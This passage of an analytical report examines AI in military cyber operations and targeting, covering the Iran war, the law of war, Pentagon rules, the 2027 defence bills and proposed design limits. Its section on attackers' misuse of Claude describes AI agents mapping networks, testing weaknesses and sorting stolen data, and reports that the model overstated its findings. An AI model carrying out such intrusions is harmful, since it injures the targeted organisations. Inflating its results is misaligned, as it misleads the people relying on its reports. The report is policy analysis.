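American cyber operations have also had short effects timed to support other forces. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, supported the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 with some of its most sophisticated action against Iran, according to The Record. In January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, during a blackout in Caracas. President Trump said the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", according to Lawfare.

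On 28 February, cyber operations helped kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Israel was watching nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and had penetrated the mobile phone networks. Intelligence staff used these to confirm that Khamenei was meeting senior officials. Another operation disrupted phones near the compound so that the guards could not receive a warning. Israel had spent years building this access.

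The cameras had shown where people normally went, but this information quickly lost much of its value once bombs fell, because people changed their habits and went to bunkers. About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down the internet across the country. Uren suggests that drastic steps like this limit cyber operations in wartime, since the more the operations achieve, the more reason the victim has to take them.

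General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described longer effects, saying that space and cyber operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively", according to Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026). RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes that Caine spoke of continuous support over the first 57 hours. The two accounts can fit together, because military radars and radios need not use the public internet. But Iran was still attacking American forces months later, so Caine's description can apply only to the opening of the war. Former officials told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected cyber units to shift towards gathering intelligence and to save some capabilities for particular moments, which makes sense if a method may work only once.

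One operation also tried to weaken morale. Shortly after the bombing began, a popular Iranian prayer app sent its users messages such as "help has arrived" and urged soldiers to lay down their weapons or change sides. Iran's forces kept fighting. Uren thinks the app was probably more valuable as a source of intelligence, because it asked users for their location. If so, the operation's main use was espionage and weakening morale was secondary, which supports Rid's view.

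AI's part in choosing these cyber targets is unknown, and there is no public evidence that it chose the cameras, the phone network or the prayer app. Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI war planning let American forces identify and engage targets at "the speed of thought", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances*, but he was talking about the operation in general.

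### Who chose the victims when AI did the hacking

The most detailed public evidence on AI in real cyber operations comes from attackers' misuse of Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic, Claude's developer, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but people chose the targets.

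But the attackers left many later choices to Claude. Once inside a network, it mapped the systems, identified the most valuable ones and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the main steps, but they mostly saw what Claude had already selected. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to keep.

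Some of the information the attackers received from Claude was wrong. It included overstated findings, passwords that did not work, and public information presented as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything. An army that relied on such reports to assess damage would have the same problem, and a false report of success is harder to spot when nobody can photograph the damage.

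By September 2026 the methods had spread to criminals and lone activists. Anthropic found that people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but AI agents carried out or coordinated most of the operations. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over a year, and concluded that skill in organising agents now distinguishes the most dangerous attackers better than technical skill does. These reports cover only the misuse of Claude that Anthropic noticed.

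### What automated discovery changes

AI can now find software weaknesses that a product's maker does not know about. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had Claude search for them around the clock. Anthropic reports that a single automated process found more than a dozen possible new weaknesses in network equipment in one month, and that the group separately confirmed several in a major security product. A Russian espionage group used AI to rebuild its tools whenever security software detected them.

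This weakens two of Sutherland's objections. A cyber unit's stock of usable weaknesses drains and refills like the London economists' pool of German fighters. If a unit has 12 and defenders fix three a month, it runs out after four months unless it finds more. If AI finds three new ones each month, the unit can keep attacking and has less reason to save a weakness for the right moment. But defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses faster, so it is not clear which side gains more.

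AI does not weaken the other objections. It does not stop an engineer from closing a switch by hand or make civilians blame their own government for a blackout. It makes getting into a system easier, but the evidence from Ukraine and Iran suggests that achieving anything lasting once inside is harder.

Armed forces are nevertheless interested in using AI for cyber operations. In February 2026 the Pentagon was in talks with AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*, which summarises the *Financial Times*. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States had already attacked Chinese infrastructure and prepared access to it, according to MLex's *China raises 'serious concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure* (2026).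 *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of the Chinese military's requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024, including requests for AI for cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

The US Army's cyber command has gone beyond reconnaissance with an early-stage programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, described in documents that Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. The programme would build agents that move through an adversary's networks by themselves, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". That phrase doesn't make clear whether a person would identify the targets beforehand or the agent would do so along the way, which is the most important question. The command has also planned a defensive team made up entirely of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for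 network operations* (2026).

### Lists ordered by what is easiest to enter

If AI can test thousands of systems for weaknesses, planners may first list the ones it can enter and then look for reasons to attack them. Hospitals, water companies and town councils would be near the top of such a list because they often have old software and few security staff, whereas well-run military networks are hard to enter. This is an inference, since no public source shows an armed force ranking its cyber targets this way.

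It could happen even if planners use a sensible-looking formula. The scores in this table are invented. The last column multiplies each target's military value by the chance of getting in.

| Target | Military value out of 10 | Chance of entry | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence network | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Army fuel system | 7 | 10% | 0.7 |
| City water company | 3 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Hospital group | 2 | 70% | 1.4 |

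The hospitals rank first although they have the lowest military value. The highest military value in the table is only five times the lowest, but the highest chance of entry is 35 times the lowest, so ease of entry largely decides the order. The ranking also depends on somebody having given the hospitals a military value of 2, perhaps because they treat soldiers. A planner who had to explain how closing a hospital would help win the war might have given them a zero, which would have removed them from the list.

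Some evidence of this process comes from outside armies. Criminals have long scanned the internet and attacked whatever was open, and AI lets them do it faster. Just Security describes the 2025 espionage campaign similarly, as high-volume hacking in which the group tried 30 organisations and took data where it could. The group with the two undergraduates went further, with software that scanned for exposed systems and used each round's findings to expand the set of targets for the next. The organisations it got into included an education company and a retailer. On the military side, UNN's *Pentagon initiates creation of AI tools for automated cyberattacks* compares the planned reconnaissance of China to trying locks until one opens.

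States with a clear purpose do pursue difficult targets. The Russian group concentrated on Ukraine's government, its armed forces and makers of drone technology, and Israel spent years getting into Tehran's phone networks. But even when targets are well chosen, attackers can go through civilian systems if these are the easiest way in. To reach guests of interest, the Russian group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency that did not fit its usual pattern.

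Private companies could make the problem worse. *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets. If a government paid such firms for each successful intrusion, the firms would have a reason to pick easy targets, much as General Clark's staff in the Kosovo war had a reason to pick targets that would win approval.

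In a foreword to Anderson's study, Warden complains of airmen who use their technology "to do something, anything, with little regard for the targets actually needed". In early 1942 the RAF similarly bombed towns because it could hit little else, and Cherwell's justification came after the order. A cyber unit that can get into a water company but not an air-defence network will be tempted to choose the water company and justify the choice afterwards.

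## Rules and design limits for targeting systems

Under the law of war, a planner who wants to attack a water company has to be able to explain how the company contributes to the enemy's military action. It is not enough that the company's network is easy to enter. Airmen in the 1920s did not have to show such a contribution. The Hague rules of 1907 banned the bombardment of undefended towns, but a lawyer could argue that a city with anti-aircraft guns was defended, however far it lay from the front.

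### From the Hague draft to Additional Protocol I

In the winter of 1922–23, jurists from six countries, including Britain and the United States, drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague. Article 22 banned bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civilian population". Article 24 listed what aircraft could attack: troops, military works and depots, important arms factories, and transport lines that armies used. Crews were not to attack such a target if they could hit it only by bombing civilians indiscriminately. No government made the draft binding. Five months after the jurists finished, the British air staff argued over whether to bomb civilians openly. It settled on attacking military objectives near populated areas, which would have fitted the wording of Article 22 and still caused panic.

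Binding rules came in 1977 with Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Four of its articles matter most for target lists.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 48 | Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and attack only the military ones. |
| 51 | It bans violence or threats whose primary purpose is to terrorise civilians. It also bans bombardment that treats separate military objectives in a town as one, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. |
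| 52 | A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a house or school is civilian. |
| 57 | People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. |

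Article 51 prohibits the area bombing that Portal ordered in 1942, but its ban on terror covers only attacks whose primary purpose is to terrorize civilians. An air force that wants to frighten a city can still attack a real military objective there, provided that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. To find a violation of the terror ban, a court would need evidence of the attacker's purpose beyond the target list.

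A high confidence score does not satisfy Article 52 either. The score may indicate that a building closely resembles a barracks, but under the article the attacker must also assess what the building contributes to military action and what destroying it now would gain. The presumption that a school is not in military use applies only when someone doubts how it is being used, and the reviewers of the Minab entry seem to have trusted its label.

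Governments generally take "feasible" in Article 57 to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. If a commander cuts the review staff and demands more targets, less checking is practicable, and the commander could use that as an excuse for checking less. The article sets no minimum review time or number of reviewers.

### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Germany, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, so the protocol did not bind any of the three main parties to the Iran war of 2026.

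States that have not ratified Additional Protocol I still have to follow customary law, the rules that bind all states because states generally observe them as law. The ban on attacking civilians, the duty to verify targets and the rule against excessive harm are all customary, and the United States accepts the protocol's basic definition of a military objective. The main disagreements are about what that definition covers.

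### Dual-use objects and war-sustaining industry

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions has no separate category for dual-use objects. If a power station's military use meets the test in Article 52, the station is a military objective. Harm to the civilians who depend on it counts only when the attacker weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and lawyers disagree about how much of that harm to include. In 1991 American-led bombing cut off most of Iraq's electricity, which stopped water-treatment and sewage plants. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must count foreseeable indirect harm, such as disease from dirty water. The Pentagon's law of war manual lets commanders exclude harm that is too remote. A program that estimates only blast deaths leaves out all indirect harm, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

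Lawyers also disagree about buildings that fighters use only in part. Some say that half a floor of Hamas offices makes the whole tower a military objective. Others say that if the attacker can hit the offices separately, only the offices are a military objective. Accurate weapons have made the narrower view more practical.

The dispute over industrial targets continues the argument of the old production school. The protocol requires a target to contribute to "military action". The American manual also counts objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability as targets, and cites the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton, which the South sold to pay for weapons. From 2015, the United States used similar reasoning to justify bombing Islamic State's oil trade and stores of cash. The Red Cross and many governments reject this reading, because nearly everything a country can tax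 or export helps pay for its wars.

The production school's best targets do not need the American reading. The synthetic oil plants of 1944 supplied tanks and aircraft directly, so they would pass the narrower test. The disagreement matters when the expected effect is financial. Whether a refinery is a lawful target can then depend on what it does for the enemy. If Ukraine bombs a Russian refinery because it fuels the army, most lawyers would accept the target. If the only reason is to reduce export income, Ukraine needs the American argument.

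President Trump's threat to destroy one Iranian bridge or power plant for each ship attacked fits neither reading well. Some of those bridges may have carried missiles and been lawful targets. But Article 52 requires attackers to judge each object in the circumstances at the time, and Trump's rule depends only on how many ships Iran has attacked. The protocol also bans reprisals against civilian objects, though the United States has never accepted that ban.

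### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who explains that this does not require manual control, so a person can assess the area and launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

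Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues want it to report extensions as well, since a waiver could otherwise last for years without further scrutiny.

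The directive applies to decision support only in limited cases. It classifies a weapon that points out and ranks targets for its operator as semi-autonomous, and generally exempts it from the senior reviews. Planning software such as the Maven Smart System is not a weapon, so the directive requires no senior signatures for a program that proposes a thousand targets for people to approve, though it may require several for a drone that picks its own target.

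On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. There appears to be no public sign that it has. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved quickly to reorganise. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that guidance with deadlines for the new command came two months after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

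### The 2027 defence bill

Congress usually sets military policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The House and Senate versions for 2027 deal with different parts of the problem.

The House version comes closer to covering target lists. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to write rules on approval, testing, human involvement and audits for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, expressly including target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change". He says planners now ask AI to decide what is right to attack, as well as how to attack it. He argues that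 a conventional staff has many kinds of expertise and some built-in checks, while it is almost impossible to understand how AI reached its decision.

The Senate version has more detailed requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the systems, which would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The text would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI choosing nuclear targets.

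O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, credit the Senate provision to Mark Kelly, though the Arms Control Association traces most of the text to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and substantial parts to Kelly's own bill. They write that the provision would effectively override Trump's order by keeping people in the "kill chain". This probably overstates its effect, because the text keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment, which never required a person to pick each target. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Kelly voted against the whole bill because of its cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress.

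| Measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | In force; update overdue |
| House defence bill | Those weapons and AI that recommends or influences the use of force | The House passed it in July |
| Senate defence bill | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Committee approved it in June, 18 to 9 |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Human final decision on lethal force | Members of both parties introduced it in the House in July |

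The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the separate bill on lethal force. Neither version of the defence bill seems to have become law. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the November spending bill, still cites the defence bill by its Senate number.

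The two versions would work best together, with the House's scope and the Senate's level of detail. The House would bring programs like Maven under the rules but give the Pentagon a year to write them, while the Senate would put more of the requirements into law. If the final act instead takes the Senate's scope and the House's level of detail, it could leave target lists almost unchanged.

### Talks at the United Nations

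Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but no binding treaty on them is in force. A group of experts was given until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so one government can block the result. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, with Russia voting against.

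The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Gospel, Lavender and Maven fall outside that description as long as a person approves each strike, however quickly. A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 covers decision-support systems, and dozens of governments have endorsed it, but it is not binding. An ambitious Geneva treaty could still leave most machine-made target lists to the existing law of war.

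### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company can also set limits in a contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Talks failed, and in early 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security.

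Courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to one.

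In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is a fair worry about any limit that a supplier controls and a commander does not fully understand, but it applies much less to limits that the armed forces write, test and rehearse themselves.

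Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to restrict AI-generated target lists. A system that ranks buildings for an officer to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon, so neither of the disputed restrictions clearly covers it. The Pentagon can also buy a model from another company on different terms. A contract can restrict only how one company's product is used, so it cannot set a common standard for how an air force chooses targets.

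### Seven design limits

The armed forces could also build the following limits into the software and the procedures around it. Current bills support some of these limits, while others are only inferences from past failures.

| Limit | Failure it addresses | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Written aim and theory of effect for each class of target | Lists that grow without a purpose | The London economists' rules of 1943 |
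| Barred categories | Rankings that favour easy civilian targets | The law of war; the Senate's nuclear ban is a narrow example |
| Expiry dates | Old entries that nobody has checked | Inferred from Minab |
| Nomination rate tied to review capacity | Approval within seconds | Inferred from accounts of Lavender and Maven |
| Independent team that argues against targets | Mistakes and assumptions that a whole staff shares | Inferred from the wartime disputes and the 2003 Iraq operations centre |
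| Damage assessment by outsiders | Planners who judge their own success | The Butt Report and the post-war surveys |
| Records of who approved what | Responsibility spread over many people | House and Senate bills |

#### A written aim for each class

A staff can write a page about each class of target, even when 13,000 targets are too many to write about individually at length. A sentence is enough for missile launchers. For bridges, the page would name the traffic that planners want to stop, the other routes it could take, the date by which that traffic should fall, and the evidence that would show the plan had failed. The software would not rank bridges until a named officer had signed the page.

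Suppose the page predicts that cutting six bridges will halve military traffic to a port within two weeks. If traffic has fallen by only a tenth by then, that class of target comes off the list until the staff writes a better reason. Even a poor prediction would be useful, because someone could later show that it was wrong. The page would also help a court or an inspector judge whether the attack was meant to serve a military purpose or to frighten civilians.

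The London economists asked for most of this in 1943, and Steven Feldstein's criticism of the Iran campaign supports similar requirements. Neither defence bill seems to require it. The bills deal mainly with whether a system works as intended and whether people can control it, and a system could pass both tests while producing a list of targets that serves no clear aim.

#### Barred categories

Giving a hospital a low score for military value does not reliably protect it. In the invented cyber ranking, the hospital group came first despite its low military value. A rule barring hospitals and drinking-water systems as targets would remove them before the program calculates any scores.

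The law makes exceptions, for example when fighters launch attacks from a hospital, so an absolute ban would be stricter than the law. A better rule would forbid the machine to nominate such places and let a person do so by hand, with a written reason and a senior lawyer's approval. This limit depends on correct labels, so it would not have protected the school in Minab.

#### Expiry dates

Each target entry would carry the date someone last confirmed it with new evidence. After a set time without new confirmation, the system would no longer pass it on for approval. A launcher's position might expire within an hour and a factory's after a year.

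Checking fixed sites takes a modest amount of staff time. If a command has 10,000 sites on file and each yearly check takes two hours, the work adds up to 20,000 hours a year, or about ten full-time analysts. Even if the checks took five times as long, the 50 analysts needed would be a small part of a large command's staff.

An expiry date has to block the target entry rather than just trigger a warning, because commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the Iran war. An officer could still override the block in an emergency, but would have to sign for it. Analysts would also need a rule against renewing an entry based on its old label or an old picture. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote on Minab, blames both the people who neglected the database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". An expiry date addresses both problems,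 because fast target selection has to wait for the slower work of updating the database.

The "rapid revalidation" in the House bill refers to retesting the AI system, perhaps after an update, and a retested system can still read an old target entry.

#### A rate that reviewers can handle

A simple formula would set the largest number of targets that the software may nominate in a day:

Targets per day = reviewers × hours of review each ÷ hours needed per target

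Twenty reviewers who each work eight hours have 160 hours in total. They can check 960 launchers at ten minutes each, or 40 houses at four hours each. If they check 600 launchers, which takes 100 hours, they have time left for 15 houses. If the commander wants 30 houses checked, the team needs more reviewers or has to check fewer launchers.

A command could evade the limit by declaring that a house needs only five minutes of review. Someone outside the command should therefore set the review times, using exercises with planted mistakes. If reviewers catch nine out of ten mistakes with four hours per target but only half with one hour, the command at least knows how many more mistakes it would miss by working faster.

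#### A team that argues against targets

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to argue against its prevailing view. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack also took Israel by surprise, so the right to object is not enough. A team that reviews targets would also need access to the raw intelligence, a chief outside the commander's staff, and the power to delay a strike on a fixed target for a day.

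The team could not challenge every target on a long list, so it would examine the written reason for each class of target and a random sample of individual targets. If 5 per cent of the targets on a large list are wrong and the team checks 20 a day, it has a 64 per cent chance of drawing at least one wrong target on the first day and about a 95 per cent chance within three days. Recognising that a target is wrong is harder than drawing one, so the team should not rely on the same map and ranking as the people it checks.

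#### Outside assessment and records

The Senate's collection of failures and near misses would help investigators find software that mislabels buildings, but not judge whether destroying correctly labelled buildings did any good. To find that out, Congress or the defence secretary would need assessors who did not choose the targets and whose careers do not depend on the result. The assessors would start during the war, while commanders can still change their plans, and would check whether the predictions in the written aims were coming true.

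The Senate would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for ensuring that AI systems work in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. Even if Congress passes a good testing rule, the office could have too few people to carry it out.

Record-keeping requirements have the most support in Congress. The House text calls for procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and stop a use of force, and the Senate text calls for the data and logic behind target selection. A useful record would cover decisions made before the final approval, naming whoever set the cutoff score, the weights and the limit on civilian deaths. It should also show how long the reviewer had the file open and include rejected targets.

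For a language model, the record should contain the model version, the request and every document the model received. A model's written explanation is useful, but it may not describe how the model produced its answer. Investigators with the original inputs could rerun the request and see what changes when they remove a document.

### Delay, rivals and box-ticking

An extra hour of review may give a launcher time to fire at a city and kill people. Organised argument can also cause harmful delays when the targets are fixed. In 1944, the dispute over bombing railways held up the oil offensive for two months. Output at Germany's synthetic oil plants fell by about 209,000 tons a month once the main raids began. If the bombers could have done the same damage two months earlier, the delay left Germany with roughly 400,000 tons of extra oil. Retired general Bill Bender, who supports oversight by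 Congress, warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities.

This is a good reason to exempt launchers and other urgent military targets from the slower checks, but a weak one for exempting buildings that have been on file for years, since most of the work on them can be done before a war. Strikes on bad targets also waste time, aircraft and missiles, so a check that removes those targets may speed up the whole campaign.

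Supporters of fast adoption argue that rivals will not wait. Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 contains the phrase "speed wins", and the Chinese military has asked its suppliers for AI targeting tools. The United States could not rely on China to accept the same limits, because inspectors can count missiles far more easily than check a cutoff score or an expiry rule in secret software.

The limits must be worth having even if no rival adopts them, and several probably are. Hitting a real headquarters instead of a school gives the enemy no advantage, and an air force that stops bombing useless bridges has more bombs left for useful ones. In a war with China, finding and hitting launchers first could matter enormously, but it isn't clear that more speed would have stopped Iran from attacking American forces months into the war.

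The danger of box-ticking is more serious. Basumallik and colleagues use almost the same phrase about a Pentagon committee that Congress created to prepare for advanced AI. The committee has to meet only once every three months and has no staff or budget of its own. Another provision requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but it defines "major" as having at least 500 users a year. A specialised targeting tool with 400 users could therefore go unassessed, however many strikes it influences.

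A written aim is especially easy to turn into a formality. In 1999, NATO's staff found they could link almost anything to the Serbian government, and a language model could now write a plausible link for each of 2,000 targets in minutes. Requiring a dated prediction would help if someone outside the staff checks it and can remove that class of targets from the list, but without that power the requirement would only make a bad list look better.

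Some of these limits are much easier for staff to evade than others. Software can enforce an expiry date or a daily maximum, and it records who overrides them. An independent team or an outside assessor depends much more on whether commanders want to hear objections. Congress could start with the limits that software can enforce and require a review of all the limits after a year or two, as Basumallik and colleagues suggest for detailed rules in general. The review would also address Bender's concern that old restrictions might remain in force after the software has improved.
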